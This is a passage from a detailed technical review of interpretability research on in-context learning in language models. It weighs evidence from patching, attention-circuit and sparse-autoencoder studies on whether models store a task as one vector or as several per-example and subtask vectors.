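But the same comparison casts doubt on the idea that sorting tasks are special. In the table below, "sorting" is the average over the four tasks, with the 2-D task counted twice, once with eight examples and once with sixteen. All the vectors come from one prompt.

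| Model | Tasks | Single vector | Per-example vectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | Sorting | 55% | 62% |
| LLaMA 7B | Knowledge | 61% | 73% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Sorting | 60% | 69% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Knowledge | 83% | 82% |

Qwen2.5 7B behaves as Zheng and colleagues predict, with a gap between the per-example vectors and the single vector on sorting tasks but not on knowledge tasks. In LLaMA 7B, the per-example vectors have a larger advantage on knowledge tasks. An error in extracting the single vector probably doesn't explain this, because Zheng and colleagues' single vector scores 83% on capitals and 75% on antonyms, within a point of what Hendel and colleagues found for the same model. Copying the answer tokens seems to be the more effective patch, at least for LLaMA 7B.

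### The two prompts are not equivalent

One likely reason is that the two patches go into different prompts. With the query "dog", the single vector goes into

> dog →

while the per-example vectors go into something like

> table → 1, pen → 1, rabbit → 0, dog →

The labels are random, but they still show that the answer should be 0 or 1. The single vector has to supply this format as well as the rule. Zheng and colleagues report that when patching the single vector fails, the model often produces something other than a label.

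Yang, Cho and Inoue (2025), in *Localizing Task Recognition and Task Learning in In-Context Learning*, measured the two requirements separately on seven classification datasets. They tracked accuracy and the proportion of outputs that were valid labels, which accuracy can't exceed. When they disabled the 3% of attention heads that most strongly promote the labels as a group, the proportion fell from nearly 100% to about 20%, and accuracy collapsed too. Disabling the heads that favour the right label over the wrong ones lowered accuracy by about 30%, but most outputs were still valid labels. They conclude that failing to recognise the set of labels is the main reason models do badly on zero-shot prompts.

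In GPT-J, the function vectors of Todd and colleagues scored 33 points higher in prompts with shuffled examples than in zero-shot prompts. That difference is far larger than any gap between the two kinds of vector in the sorting results for LLaMA 7B or Qwen2.5 7B. The tasks were different, and part of the gain came from the shuffled examples themselves, so the figure can't be used as a correction. But it is large enough that the prompt alone could account for the per-example advantage.

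With eight examples, the per-example patch also copies eight hidden states, while the single-vector patch copies only one. It would be unsurprising if the larger patch did somewhat better even when both used the same prompt.

One difference works in the opposite direction. Before the patched layer, the model can already use the random pairs, some of which contradict the rule. This could make the per-example vectors less effective than they would be with a zero-shot prompt.

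A fairer test would be to patch the single vector into the prompt with random labels too. Researchers could also compare only the probabilities of 0 and 1. A vector that held the rule but failed to convey the labels would then score well, and one without the rule would score near 50%.

### Models that reverse the pattern

Vicuna 7B, a chat model based on LLaMA, is the clearest counterexample. On 2-D points, it gets 57% right with eight examples and 58% with sixteen. With the per-example vectors it gets 57% and 55%, and with the single averaged vector it gets 80%. On digits, it gets 71% with the examples, 64% with the per-example vectors, and 78% with the averaged vector.

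An accuracy of 80% is too high for a vector that conveys only the labels, so one vector can encode a boundary between two categories, at least in a form that Vicuna's later layers can use. But Vicuna may not form such a vector when it answers a single prompt, since the vector from one prompt scores only 59%.

Other models reverse the pattern on some tasks. In Pythia 12B, the averaged single vector scores 72% on simple strings and the per-example vectors score 59%. In LLaMA 13B, the averaged vector scores 62% on digits and the per-example vectors 53%. Across nine of the models, with 2.8 to 13 billion parameters, there are 45 comparisons on sorting tasks, counting the two sizes of 2-D prompt separately. The per-example vectors beat the averaged single vector in 30, tie in one and lose in 14. Some of these comparisons mean little because the model can't do the task. Vicuna 13B, for example,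 never gets above 53% on sorting even with examples.

Per-example vectors have their largest advantages over the averaged single vector on a knowledge task, antonyms. In Pythia 12B, the single vector scores 14% and the per-example vectors 68%, above the 55% the model scores with the examples themselves. In Pythia 2.8B, the two kinds of vector score 13% and 63%. The antonym relation doesn't depend on combining many examples, so the single vector must fail for some other reason. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that neither kind of vector works consistently across tasks and models, and that they have not found the cause.

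They also tried two tasks with longer answers in Llama 3 8B. The per-example vectors scored 81% on translation and 61% on two-digit addition, compared with 79% and 50% for the single vector. Each score comes from only 100 test items, too few to give the 11-point gap on addition much weight. Addition also isn't a rule-induction task, since a query such as "11+22 =" already indicates what to do.

### Averaging the answer tokens

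A further test replaced each per-example vector in a prompt with the mean of all the per-example vectors in that prompt. One would expect this to harm sorting more than capitals, because in sorting the mean mixes states at 0 with states at 1.

Zheng and colleagues found the opposite. In LLaMA 7B, the mean scored 0% on all five knowledge tasks. It matched the separate vectors on simple strings, at 66%, and scored 60% on digits, where the separate vectors scored 65%. On complex strings and 2-D points, it scored 38–43%. In Qwen2.5 7B, the mean scored 0–1% on knowledge tasks and 46–62% on sorting. In Vicuna 7B, it reached 70% on simple strings, one point below the score with real examples.

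Zheng and colleagues take the poor scores as evidence that the vectors hold different information, which a mean can't preserve. That explanation would be natural if averaging had hurt the sorting tasks most. It is harder to reconcile with their account of knowledge tasks, in which the per-example vectors converge in later layers to form a single task vector. If "converge" means that the vectors become alike, averaging should do the least harm to knowledge tasks. Both claims could hold if it means only that the vectors' information comes together at the last separator, because the states at the answer tokens could still be quite different.

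The score of 0% is also lower than losing the task would explain. In Hendel and colleagues' test, LLaMA 7B named 28% of capitals correctly with no examples and no patch, so patching in the mean must also disrupt the model. The model may never have encountered a state that mixes a few city names, but that can't be the whole explanation, because Zheng and colleagues also averaged each answer position over many prompts, which should mix even more cities, and accuracy on capitals was still 83%. Placing the same vector at every answer token may be part of the problem, or a mean over only a few examples may keep traces of particular answers that interfere with the next one.

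When LLaMA 7B sorted digits, the averages over many prompts scored 68%, almost the same as real examples. Unless the labels always came in the same order, this average mixed 0s with 1s at each position but still kept some useful information about the rule. The rule may therefore have a component common to many examples, which a single task vector would need.

The mean fails within one prompt, yet Wang and colleagues found that a weighted sum of per-example vectors closely reproduces a prompt's function vector. These results are compatible because the two studies combine different vectors. Wang and colleagues sum attention-head outputs at the last separator, after the heads have extracted the relevant information from each example. Zheng and colleagues average whole hidden states at the answer tokens, before this extraction.

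### From "do not exist" to an "operational contrast"

Zheng and colleagues have weakened their claim against single vectors. In the abstract of their paper's first version, *Distributed Rule Vectors is A Key Mechanism* (2024), they wrote that task vectors "do not exist" in tasks whose rule has to be defined through several examples. In the 2026 abstract, they write that a global task vector "does not exist in all tasks", and especially not in those where the rule requires several examples. They now describe the division between knowledge and sorting tasks as an "operational contrast" in the limitations section.

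The 2026 paper still concludes that certain tasks, particularly sorting, lack global task vectors. This fits LLaMA 7B on simple strings, where a vector from one prompt scores 49%. But the same kind of vector scores 66% in Qwen2.5 7B, even though it is inserted into a prompt with no labels.

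## How information travels from the examples to the answer

Per-example vectors and a single task vector may be two stages of one process, in which the model stores information at the examples' answer tokens and then gathers it at the last separator. The patching results of Zheng and colleagues fit this order, since patching the per-example vectors works best in earlier layers. But this difference doesn't show that information passes from the answer tokens to the separator. To show that, researchers have to block the path between them or change the information that travels along it.

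### Label words as collecting points

In *Label Words are Anchors*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2023) proposed this order for text classification some months before the first papers on task vectors. They tested GPT2-XL (1.5 billion parameters) and GPT-J on four datasets: film review sentiment, question types, news topics and emotions in dialogue. Each prompt had one example per class.

In one test, researchers stopped the label words from drawing on the text before them. Doing this in the first five layers often changed the models' answers, but doing it in the last five made almost no difference. Isolating randomly chosen other words also made almost no difference. In later layers, the final token's weight on each label word predicted the model's answer fairly well, with a score near 0.8 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

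They also removed the examples and kept only the stored hidden states of the label words and of formatting such as "Sentiment:". GPT-J's accuracy fell only from 56.8% to 55.6%. When they kept the same words as plain text, without the stored states, it fell to 40.8%. The states must therefore hold information from the rest of the examples. For GPT2-XL, accuracy was 51.9% with full examples, 45.0% with the states and 38.8% with the plain text. The label words' states were not enough without those of the formatting, because the model then favoured common words such as "the" over the labels.

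GPT2-XL did poorly on some of these tasks. It labeled only 15% of the emotions correctly, when guessing among the four labels would give 25%. The stored states also stayed available at every layer, so the final token could have attended to them repeatedly without forming its own task vector.

### Cutting the connections between tokens

In *Contextualize-then-Aggregate*, Bakalova, Veitsman and colleagues (2025) traced the path in Gemma-2 2B for five tasks closer to those of Hendel and colleagues. To cut the connection from token A to token B, they replaced what every attention head at B draws from A with what it would have drawn from a prompt of random words, leaving B's connections to other tokens intact. The random prompt kept the separators, so the model could still detect a list of pairs.

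They first left only three kinds of connection between parts of the prompt: from each input to its own output, from each output to the last separator, and from the query to the last separator. In the capitals prompt, information can then pass from "France" to "Paris", and from "Paris", "Tokyo" and "Germany" to the last arrow, but not from "Paris" to "Tokyo". This tests whether per-example vectors are enough when the model builds each one separately.

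They then restored some connections between examples. For most tasks, each input could draw on the previous input and each output on the previous output. For capitalising, each output could draw on all earlier outputs. These are the accuracies with ten examples:

| Task | Full model | Examples kept separate | Examples connected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy a word | 100% | 96% | 96% |
| Present → past tense | 99% | 93% | 94% |
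| Person → sport | 91% | 80% | 87% |
| Country → capital | 88% | 41% | 80% |
| Capitalise a word (mousse → Mousse) | 99% | 55% | 97% |

For copying and past tenses, separate per-example vectors are nearly enough. For naming capital cities and capitalising words, accuracy roughly halves with only these vectors, and restoring the connections between examples recovers most of the loss. Those connections aren't the whole path, because with five examples they bring accuracy on capital cities to 66%, while the full model reaches 85%. Each figure comes from only 100 test prompts, so the smaller gaps may be chance.

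Larger models rely less on these connections between examples to name capitals. With the examples kept separate, Gemma-2 9B and 27B still get 78% and 80% of capitals right, compared with about 90% for the full models. Accuracy on the capitalising task gets worse, at 16% and 34%.

The information passed from earlier examples to later ones seems to be mostly about what kind of word to expect. When the task was to name a country's capital, corrupting the connections between inputs hurt performance only if the earlier inputs were replaced with words that weren't countries. In the capitalisation task with three examples, accuracy fell from 89% to 56% when the connections between outputs carried random words, but only to 81% when they carried other capitalised words.

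The connections from the outputs to the last separator also carry the relation between input and output, though they don't depend on the particular words. Bakalova and colleagues could replace the original examples in these connections with other correct pairs for the same task without losing accuracy, but wrong pairs such as "France → London" made four of the five tasks fail. The exception was naming a person's sport, where wrong pairs left over 90% of the accuracy intact, presumably because a list of athletes and sports already indicates the task.

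They also identified the ten strongest function-vector heads for each task, using Todd and colleagues' method. Most of these heads carried information from the example outputs to the last separator. Most connections between examples are in the lower half of the model, while most connections to the last separator are in the middle and upper layers. The heads that supply a function vector are therefore largely the ones that collect information from the per-example states.

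### Examples that need one another

Per-example vectors may depend on one another even in a task where separate ones normally suffice. Some English verbs have the same form in the present and the past:

> put → put, give → gave, hit → hit, notice →

Two of these examples also fit the rule "copy the word". Bakalova and colleagues made seven of ten examples ambiguous in this way. The full model still reached 95% accuracy, but accuracy fell to 56% when the examples were kept separate, mostly because the model copied the query. With a larger set of connections between examples, including some through the separators, accuracy rose to 90%.

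They then replaced the states that the last separator reads from the unambiguous examples, such as "give → gave". Accuracy fell from 90% to 46%, even though the replacements came from a prompt in which every example was unambiguous. Replacing the states of the ambiguous examples had little effect. It seems that the state at "gave" has to include information from the "put → put" examples to outweigh them.

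In the sorting tasks, too, late answer tokens might combine information about the rule from the earlier pairs. The past-tense result makes this more plausible, but it doesn't show that the state at a late answer token holds the length threshold.

### Features that detect a task and features that carry it out

Kharlapenko, Shabalin and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Sparse Feature Circuits For Studying In-Context Learning*, found a similar division with a different method. They trained sparse autoencoders, networks that re-express a hidden state as a sum of a few items, called features, from a large learned dictionary. Many features have a recognisable meaning. The researchers mainly studied Gemma-1 2B, which has 18 layers, and used 23 relations as tasks, such as antonyms, capitals and translation.

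Execution features and detection features mattered most. Execution features are active just before the model completes a task. For example, an antonym feature responds at "and" in the phrase "hot and cold". In few-shot prompts, 90% of the execution features' activity fell on arrows. Detection features respond when a task has just been completed, and 97% of their activity fell on the example outputs. Steering with detection features worked best at layer 11, one layer before the one used for execution features.

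To test whether detection features activate execution features, Kharlapenko and colleagues removed each task's strongest detection feature while holding the attention weights fixed. The matching execution features became much less active. The link was weak for two tasks, naming a person's profession and turning a verb into its "-ing" form. The strongest detector for professions was a feature for journalists, which responds more to one possible answer than to the relation between people and their professions. The researchers think their autoencoders may be too limited to capture some tasks in one feature.

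They also steered the model by adding a single execution feature to the arrow token of a zero-shot prompt. This usually raised the probability of the right answers for one task, or for a few related ones, and had little effect on other tasks. Translation tasks shared a general feature and needed a second feature for the language. So one vector at one token can have several parts, which is different from having several vectors.

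The evidence for the link is less complete than the evidence for either kind of feature. The removal test measures how active the execution features are, not whether the model still answers correctly. To measure overall performance, Kharlapenko and colleagues kept about 500 combinations of a feature and a token type and set the others to zero in the layers they studied. This preserved 60% of the performance difference between the full model and one with all the combinations removed. They also combined all example outputs into one category, so their circuit can't show whether "Paris" affects what the model stores at "Tokyo".

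### Overwriting states while the examples remain

*Single-Position Intervention Fails* (Cheng and Zhang, 2026) appears to give direct evidence against a single task vector. Cheng and Zhang gave Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct five examples of one task, then overwrote some of its hidden states with averages from ten prompts for another task. The original examples stayed in the prompt. They counted a run as a transfer if the model's answer was right for the other task.

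Overwriting a single position did not produce a transfer at any of the 28 layers, but a simple classifier could identify the task from the state at the last example token with 100% accuracy. Cheng and Zhang conclude that the model spreads the task over many tokens and that no single position controls it.

They tested two positions at every layer: the last token of the examples and the first token of the query. The single-vector account places the task at a different position, the last separator. They also tested a position labelled "separator" at layer 14, but they list it between the examples and the query and don't identify it as the token before the answer. When Hendel and colleagues overwrote the last separator, the answers mostly followed the new vector even though the prompt still showed another task.

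The two positions would also fail for simpler reasons. Changing the last example token leaves four other examples untouched, and the model's accuracy stayed at 100% even when the researchers set that token's state to zero. Changing the first query token in an early layer removes part of the word the model has to process. Cheng and Zhang suggest that earlier vectors worked because averaging over prompts captured information from many positions, but Hendel and colleagues took each of their vectors from a single prompt.

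Overwriting many positions was much more effective. These results are for moving "write the word in capitals" into prompts whose examples repeat the word, with 50 test inputs:

| States overwritten at layer 8 | Transfer |
|---|---|
| All output tokens in the examples | 94% |
| All tokens in the examples | 96% |
| Input tokens only | 0% |

Overwriting all example tokens produced 96% transfer at layer 8, but 60% at layer 10, 30% at layer 12 and 10% at layer 16. This pattern is expected if the model gathers information at the last separator, because changing the example outputs should have little effect once the separator has drawn on them.

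Transfer also required nearly all the output tokens. On average over three pairs of tasks, overwriting ten of about nineteen gave 10% transfer, and overwriting all gave 90%. Cheng and Zhang infer that every output token contributes necessary information. But the tokens they left unchanged still supported the original task, so the model may have followed whichever task had more support. That would also explain why it could do without the last example token.

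### What the overwritten states carry

The 94% applies to one pair of tasks. Over all 56 pairs, Cheng and Zhang report a mean of 16.7%, and only seven pairs reached 50%. (Their full list of pairs, for overwriting all example tokens with ten test inputs each, averages 12.3%.)

The mean is hard to interpret because some transfers were impossible. All seven transfers of "double the number" into prompts whose queries are words or strings of letters scored 0%, but doubling has no right answer for those queries. Moving "write in capitals" into doubling prompts scored 100%, but "17" in capitals is still "17", so a model could pass by copying the query. One of the more informative failures was moving sentiment labelling into antonym prompts, which worked in only 6% of runs even though many adjectives have a clear sentiment.

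Cheng and Zhang propose that the example outputs carry a template for the form of the answer, and not an abstract task. They tested pairs in which the operation stays the same and only the output differs:

| Source output → target output | Transfer |
|---|---|
| "CAT" → "CAT." | 0% |
| "5" → "five" | 0% |
| "cat cat" → "cat, cat" | 90% |
| "positive" or "negative" → "good" or "bad" | 100% |
| "positive" or "negative" → "+" or "−" | 55% |

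Under their definition, a transfer in the first row means the full stop disappears. A score of 0% means the model kept the format of the original examples, which is odd evidence that the new states carry a format. In the third and fourth rows, which are better evidence, the comma disappeared and the model wrote "positive" where its own examples used "good", so the states can carry punctuation and labels.

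They can also carry the operation. When Cheng and Zhang moved the "count the letters" task into prompts for writing in capitals, the model gave the right count for all ten test words. Information that the answer is a single digit wouldn't be enough to produce the right digit.

Misaligned positions may explain some of the failures. The researchers inserted the averaged states position by position, and an extra full stop usually makes each output a token longer, so later states could be inserted at the wrong tokens. In one test, shuffling the positions cut transfer from 95% to 55%. Transferring "repeat the word" to prompts that repeat it *n* times worked in every run when *n* was two and in none when it was three or four. Either a template or misplaced states could explain this result. Cheng and Zhang allow that the template may be only a "readout format" for a more abstract representation.

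### Gathering a task or looking up a label

The last separator could gather a description of the task that works for any query, or only the labels of examples that resemble the current query.

For the five tasks that Bakalova and colleagues studied, the evidence favours a description of the task. An attention head compares an earlier token's "key" with the receiving token's "query vector" to set how much of the earlier token's "value" to bring over. The researchers took the attention from the last separator to the example outputs and replaced its keys or query vectors with ones from other prompts for the same task. Accuracy hardly changed, going from 80% to 81% for capitals, for example. The weight the model gives to an example output such as "Paris" therefore doesn't seem to depend on whether the query is Germany or Brazil.

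In text classification, models seem to look up labels. Cho, Kato and colleagues, in *Revisiting In-context Learning Inference Circuit in Large Language Models* (2024), found that some attention heads concentrate on the labels of the right class, while most heads copy labels almost at random. Gao and Gao (2026), in *A Circuit for In-Context Learning*, tested this causally with sentences and arbitrary labels:

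> The soup was cold and the waiter rude → bar

The experiments used Qwen3-4B, SmolLM3-3B and Llama-3.2-3B, and measured how much more probable the right label was than the wrong one. Swapping the two labels throughout a prompt reversed the preference, and in Qwen the values at the label tokens carried 86% of this effect. Replacing one sentence with a sentence of the other class worked mainly through the keys, which carried 82% of the effect. Replacing it with another sentence of the same class had almost no effect. So the label token holds both the label and the class of its sentence, and later heads use the class to find a match for the query. Twenty of these heads carried about 60% of the effect of changing a sentence's class in Qwen, about half in Llama and all of it in SmolLM3.

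This is the kind of nearest-neighbour lookup that could make a single-vector patch fail, except that the model compares classes instead of whole sentences.

The lookup needs a class that the model already represents, so it may not explain the length threshold. Gao and Gao found that it failed for word parity, the third letter of a word and rules about digits, however many examples they gave. When they wrote the missing class signal into the label tokens by hand, accuracy rose from 50% to 71%. Zheng and colleagues' models did classify digits and strings with above-chance accuracy, but none of these circuit studies traces how. For capitals and past tenses, then, per-example vectors and a single vector look like successive stages of one process. The second stage need not produce a task vector when the task is to give sentences arbitrary labels.

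## Three thousand everyday tasks and a car record with three fields

Most of the tasks so far have one-word answers, but people often want longer ones from a language model, such as a translated sentence or a list sorted by type. Tikhonov, Oseledets and Tutubalina (2025), in *One Task Vector is not Enough*, tried the single vector on 3,096 everyday tasks, many with longer answers, and then examined one compound task token by token. They conclude that complex tasks rely on several vectors, one for each subtask. Each of these vectors belongs to a part of the answer, unlike Zheng and colleagues' per-example vectors.

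Tikhonov and colleagues published a revised version in July 2026 at the student research workshop of the Association for Computational Linguistics' annual meeting. The revision adds a second model to the survey and a human check of the grading. The results for the compound task are the same in both versions.

### From Alpaca instructions to few-shot tasks

The dataset, QuiteAFew, builds on Alpaca, a collection of instructions and answers that come from an OpenAI model, text-davinci-003. Many Alpaca entries give an instruction with one input and one output, but a few-shot prompt needs several pairs. Tikhonov and colleagues used other language models to write them:

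1. Qwen-2.5-72B judged whether each instruction allowed at least 30 different inputs with answers that someone could check. It rejected "What is the largest city on this continent?" because there are too few continents. It also rejected a request for a good restaurant near an address, which needs outside data and depends on taste.
2. For each of the 3,096 instructions that passed, Qwen-2.5-72B or the larger Qwen-3-235B-A22B wrote at least 30 new pairs.

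One instruction, for example, is to rewrite a sentence with a hyperbole. In one pair for this task, the input is "The water was very cold" and the output is "The water was colder than the depths of Antarctica". The tested model gets such pairs without the instruction, so it has to work out the task from them.

For each test, the researchers drew eight pairs from a task. According to the 2025 version, seven made up the prompt and the eighth was the test. The 2026 version adds that six of the seven were complete, while the seventh supplied only its input, as a dummy query. The researchers patched the single vector from that prompt into a zero-shot prompt with the eighth input and let the model write its answer. They did this ten times per task and averaged the results.

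Many of these tasks have no single right answer, so exact matching would not work. A language model scored each answer from 0 to 10 on format, meaning whether it is the right kind of thing, and on correctness, meaning whether it does the task. A wrong topic label still gets a high format score, while an answer that only repeats the input gets 0 for correctness. For the 2026 version, one person rescored 50 answers. Agreement with the model was 0.85 for correctness and 0.87 for format on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement. This is reassuring, though 50 answers is a small sample for a survey of this size.

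### Where one vector works and where it fails

The researchers tested Llama-3-8B, which has 32 layers, on 1,000 of the tasks. Correctness peaked when they patched around layer 15, and they used that layer from then on. In Qwen-3-8B, the model added in 2026, the peak came at layer 24 of 36. Both peaks were in intermediate layers, as Hendel and colleagues had found with much simpler tasks.

The scores are low. Averaged over tasks, correctness for Llama-3-8B ranged from about 1.6 to 2.8 out of 10, depending on the layer. The effect of the layer also differed greatly between tasks. Scores rose sharply near layer 15 for tasks whose instructions begin with "convert", "classify" or "analyze", but stayed about the same at every layer for those beginning with "edit" or "describe".

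Because some tasks are harder than others, Tikhonov and colleagues plotted the vector's gain over the zero-shot score against its shortfall from the few-shot score. Together, these give the share of the few-shot improvement that the vector recovers. They say the vector works well on only a small subset of tasks, but they don't say how many.

Translation into French is one of their successes. Given "The novel explores the complexities of human relationships in a dystopian future." and no examples, Llama-3-8B wrote another English sentence about a novel. With the vector, it wrote "Ce livre explore les complexités des relations humaines dans un futur dystopique", which is correct except that it translates "novel" as "book". In another success, the model labelled "World Cup football results" as "Sports", whereas its output without the vector began "A list of the".

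These are single outputs, and results on a larger set of topic labels are less impressive. *Distributional Alignment as a Criterion for Designing Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2026) includes the method of Hendel and colleagues as a baseline. On a dataset of news topics, Llama-3.1-8B scored 75% with no examples, 81% with the vector and 87% with 30 examples, so the vector recovered about half of the gain from the examples.

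The vector failed when the task was to label parts of speech. Given "We love to travel in the summer", the model with examples began "We (pronoun) love (verb)" and continued to the end of the sentence. With the vector, it only repeated the input, as it did with neither examples nor the vector. The vector also failed when the task was to sort items by type. For "Banana, Pen, Shark", the model with examples wrote "Banana: Fruit" and so on, but with the vector it listed the same three words in different orders.

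In both failures, the right answer begins with the first word of the input. At the arrow, the model only needs to produce "We" or "Banana", which it would also produce if it were copying the input. The labels come later, so the state at the arrow may contain little about them. Translation is different because the first word has to be French. Once the model has written "Ce livre", those words show which language to continue in, even if the vector has no further effect. An answer's length may therefore matter less than whether its opening words reveal the task.

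Format scores were consistently higher than correctness scores. Tikhonov and colleagues suggest that the vector may lead the model to choose from a set of classes without conveying what each class means. A similar gap between producing the labels and applying the rule appeared in the two-label sorting tasks. But the grading alone makes some gap likely, because a wrong label can score well on format, while a correct answer will rarely have the wrong format.

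The 2026 version describes the successes in Qwen-3-8B as single-step changes, such as turning a statement into a question. The failures require several steps, such as sorting a list or matching entities to attributes. This fits the idea of subtask vectors, but the survey doesn't test that idea, because the researchers patched only one vector at one position. Tikhonov and colleagues suggest that when a task fails, the vector may contain the whole task but with too much noise, or part of the task may be somewhere else in the model. They designed an experiment to look for the missing part.

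### Filling in a car record one token at a time

The task is to turn a description of a car into a record. The descriptions read like advertisements, and mention the engine, top speed, leather, mileage and price as well as the details that the record needs. One about a Mercedes in Vancouver should give

> {"color":"gray","city":"Vancouver","model":"AMG GT"}

This format, called JSON, is a common way to store data. Each prompt contains seven descriptions with their records, and the three fields are always in the same order. The experiment uses layer 15 and goes as follows:

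1. Run the model on the examples. Save the hidden state at the arrow and at every token of the last example's record, which in this case is for a green car in Berlin.
2. In a prompt without examples, give the model the new description and the correct record up to some point, such as the colon after "color".
3. Overwrite the state at that colon with one of the saved states, and see whether the model's next token is right. Here it should be "gray".
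4. Repeat with each of the saved states, at each point in the record, and once with no patch.

For the Mercedes, only the state saved from the colon before "green" produced "gray". The states from the colons before the city and the model did not. For the city, the state from the colon before "Berlin" produced "V", the first token of "Vancouver", but the model also produced "V" with no patch. As with the colour, only one state produced each of these field names. The model wrote "city" only with the state from the comma before "city" in the example, and "model" only with the state from the comma before "model".

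The arrow's state never produced the right next token in the record, even at the arrow itself, where the model only had to open the bracket. In the 2025 version, Tikhonov and colleagues write that the first "real" task vector was at the opening bracket, not at the arrow. In the 2026 version, they replace this with the more general statement that the most decisive states seem to emerge close to where the model needs them.

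They then repeated the comparison with 100 pairs of a prompt and a test description. They took the single vector from the last arrow of the prompt with examples and inserted it once, at the arrow after the new description. They took each subtask vector from the matching token of an example's record and inserted it just before the token they were measuring. The table gives the average probability of the correct token.

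| Next token | No patch | Single vector | Subtask vectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Field name "color" | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.81 |
| Colour of this car | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.61 |
| Field name "city" | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.74 |
| City of this car | 0.54 | 0.55 | 0.93 |
| Field name "model" | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.42 |
| Model of this car | 0.39 | 0.39 | 0.83 |

The subtask vectors raise all six probabilities, and the single vector raises none by more than 0.01. Tikhonov and colleagues conclude that the task has many vectors rather than one. Without a patch, the probabilities are higher for the city and the car model than for the colour. They attribute this to the part of the record already in place, since the language model can use the complete colour field when it reaches the city.

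### Field names could be copies

The field names are weak evidence for subtask vectors. The word after the opening bracket is "color" in the example and should be "color" in the new record too. By layer 15, the saved state may already encode "color" as the likely next word. Patching would then carry over that prediction, and using a dummy query doesn't rule this out when the right answer is the same for every query.

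The values are better evidence because they differ between cars. The borrowed state raises the probability of the right colour from 0.02 to 0.61, whereas a copied prediction would give "green" for the grey Mercedes. The state must therefore help the language model find the colour in the new description. The results for city and car model support the same conclusion, though the language model finds these values fairly often without a patch.

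Tikhonov and colleagues don't report the probabilities with all seven examples in the prompt, so the exact share recovered can't be calculated. But a probability can't exceed 1, so the subtask vectors must recover at least 60% of the possible gain for the colour (0.59 / 0.98), 85% for the city and 72% for the model. These are large effects for a change to one hidden state.

It isn't obvious why the right colour is so unlikely without a patch, given that the field name "color" is already there. Perhaps the model tends to write "Gray" with a capital, or to describe the shade in some other way, and the measure counts only the exact token. If so, part of the improvement could come from information about how the examples write colours rather than which detail to look for.

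### One patch against a patch at every step

The comparison between the single vector and the subtask vectors is uneven. A subtask vector replaces the state from which the language model predicts the next token, so it affects that prediction directly. The single vector is patched in earlier, at the arrow. In the Mercedes record, the colon before the car model's name comes twelve tokens after the arrow, so the patch can affect the prediction there only if attention heads in the later layers bring information forward from the arrow.

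The single vector might therefore lack the information about colour, city and model, as Tikhonov and colleagues believe, or the later tokens might not use that information.

The single vector's lack of any effect is also a little surprising on the paper's own account. If the vector held just the first subtask, one would expect it to help at least with the colour field. In other tasks with several parts, vectors often help with the first part of the answer and then fade. Here the model has to write the bracket first, and the averages leave the bracket out. The vector may only help the model open the record, but the Mercedes case suggests that it doesn't do even that. The patch may also work poorly for this task, in which case its failure is only weak evidence of what the model stores at the arrow when it has examples.

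One remedy would be to insert the single vector at the later steps too. Li and colleagues did something close to this in six Gemma 3 and Qwen3 models, with prompts that combine different tasks:

> upper, Greece, artists → lower, Athens, artistes

The model has to give an antonym, then a capital, then a French translation. Li and colleagues overwrote the state at a comma in the answer, just before the next part. They replaced it with either the state from the token before the whole answer, which is the usual single vector, or the state from the matching comma in a prompt with examples.

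| State inserted at the comma | Accuracy on the next part of the answer |
|---|---|
| From the token before the answer | 0.1–0.4% |
| From the matching comma | 20–46% |

Both states go into the same position at the same point in the answer, so distance can't explain the difference. Copying can't explain it either, because the right word depends on the new query. This result supports subtask vectors more strongly than the uneven comparison in the car experiment does, and it covers more models. Li and colleagues say their result is consistent with that of Tikhonov and colleagues. They also note that the matching commas recover less than a single vector does on a one-part task, and suggest that a later subtask may be spread over the commas and the token before the answer.

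Even this control can cause errors, because overwriting the comma's state removes what the model had computed there, including how much of the answer it had already written. With the state from before the answer in its place, the model might start again and give another antonym. That would count as an error even though the vector had worked for the first subtask. In the car experiment, the unpatched model correctly completed "Vancouver" after the "V", but it failed to do so with every patched-in state.

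Adding the single vector to the comma's own state would do less damage than overwriting that state. Recording the wrong answers would also help explain the errors. If the model gives an antonym when it should name a capital, the vector contains the first subtask, but if the answer is unrelated, the patch has probably just disrupted the model.

### A subtask or a plain request

Another possible explanation for the results for the values is that the borrowed state carries a request such as "give the colour", which a model can follow without having learned anything from examples.

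Variengien and Winsor (2023), in *Look Before You Leap*, found states of this kind in prompts with a text and a question. One prompt might tell a story and ask for the city where it takes place, while another tells a different story and asks for the main character's name. The researchers copied the hidden state at the last token of the first prompt into the second. In Pythia 2.8B, the result depended on the layer:

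- Up to layer 13, the patch made no difference, and the model named the character in the second story.
- Around layers 15 and 16, it named the city in the second story, as accurately as it normally answers such questions.
- After layer 27, it named the city in the first story.

A state from the middle layers can contain the question without the answer, and the later layers can apply that question to a new text. Variengien and Winsor tested 106 combinations of models and tasks, with models from 125 million to 70 billion parameters. In 98 of them, transferring the state at the best layer gave the answer to the transferred question at least 70% of the probability that the model normally gives to correct answers.

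Sen Sharma, Rogers and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Process Lists With General Filter Heads*, traced similar requests to particular attention heads in a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. When the model has to find the fruit in a list, these heads' query vectors at the end of the prompt encode what to look for. The researchers moved those query vectors into a prompt that asked for the vehicle in another list. In 86% of tests, the model then favoured the fruit in the new list over the other items. The heads also worked for professions in 84% of tests, but for rhyming words in only 4%. Such heads should be able to find meaningful details like a car's colour and city.

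The same study gives a reason to doubt that the model normally works this way when it has examples. When the question came before the list, moving the query vectors had much less effect. The model could check each item while reading it and store the result there, instead of searching at the end. In a prompt with seven car records, the examples likewise show which details are needed before the new description begins, so the model could mark "gray" as the colour straight away. It can't do this in the patched prompt, because nothing before the description mentions a record. The patches show that a state at the colon is enough to find the colour, but not that the model needs one when it has the examples.

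A researcher could easily test the request explanation by giving the model one description of another car, with no examples, asking for its colour, and saving the hidden state just before the answer. If this state works as well as the one from the example record, the "subtask vector" is an ordinary request that the field name or a question can produce. If the state from the record works much better, it must contain something from the examples.

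### How far the car result extends

Tikhonov and colleagues' evidence for several vectors comes from one synthetic task in one model. In the 2026 version, they write that their findings "hold across both model families" and no longer list the use of a single model as a limitation. But the results for Qwen-3-8B come from the survey. The car experiment still uses layer 15, which was chosen for Llama-3-8B, and its averages haven't changed since 2025.

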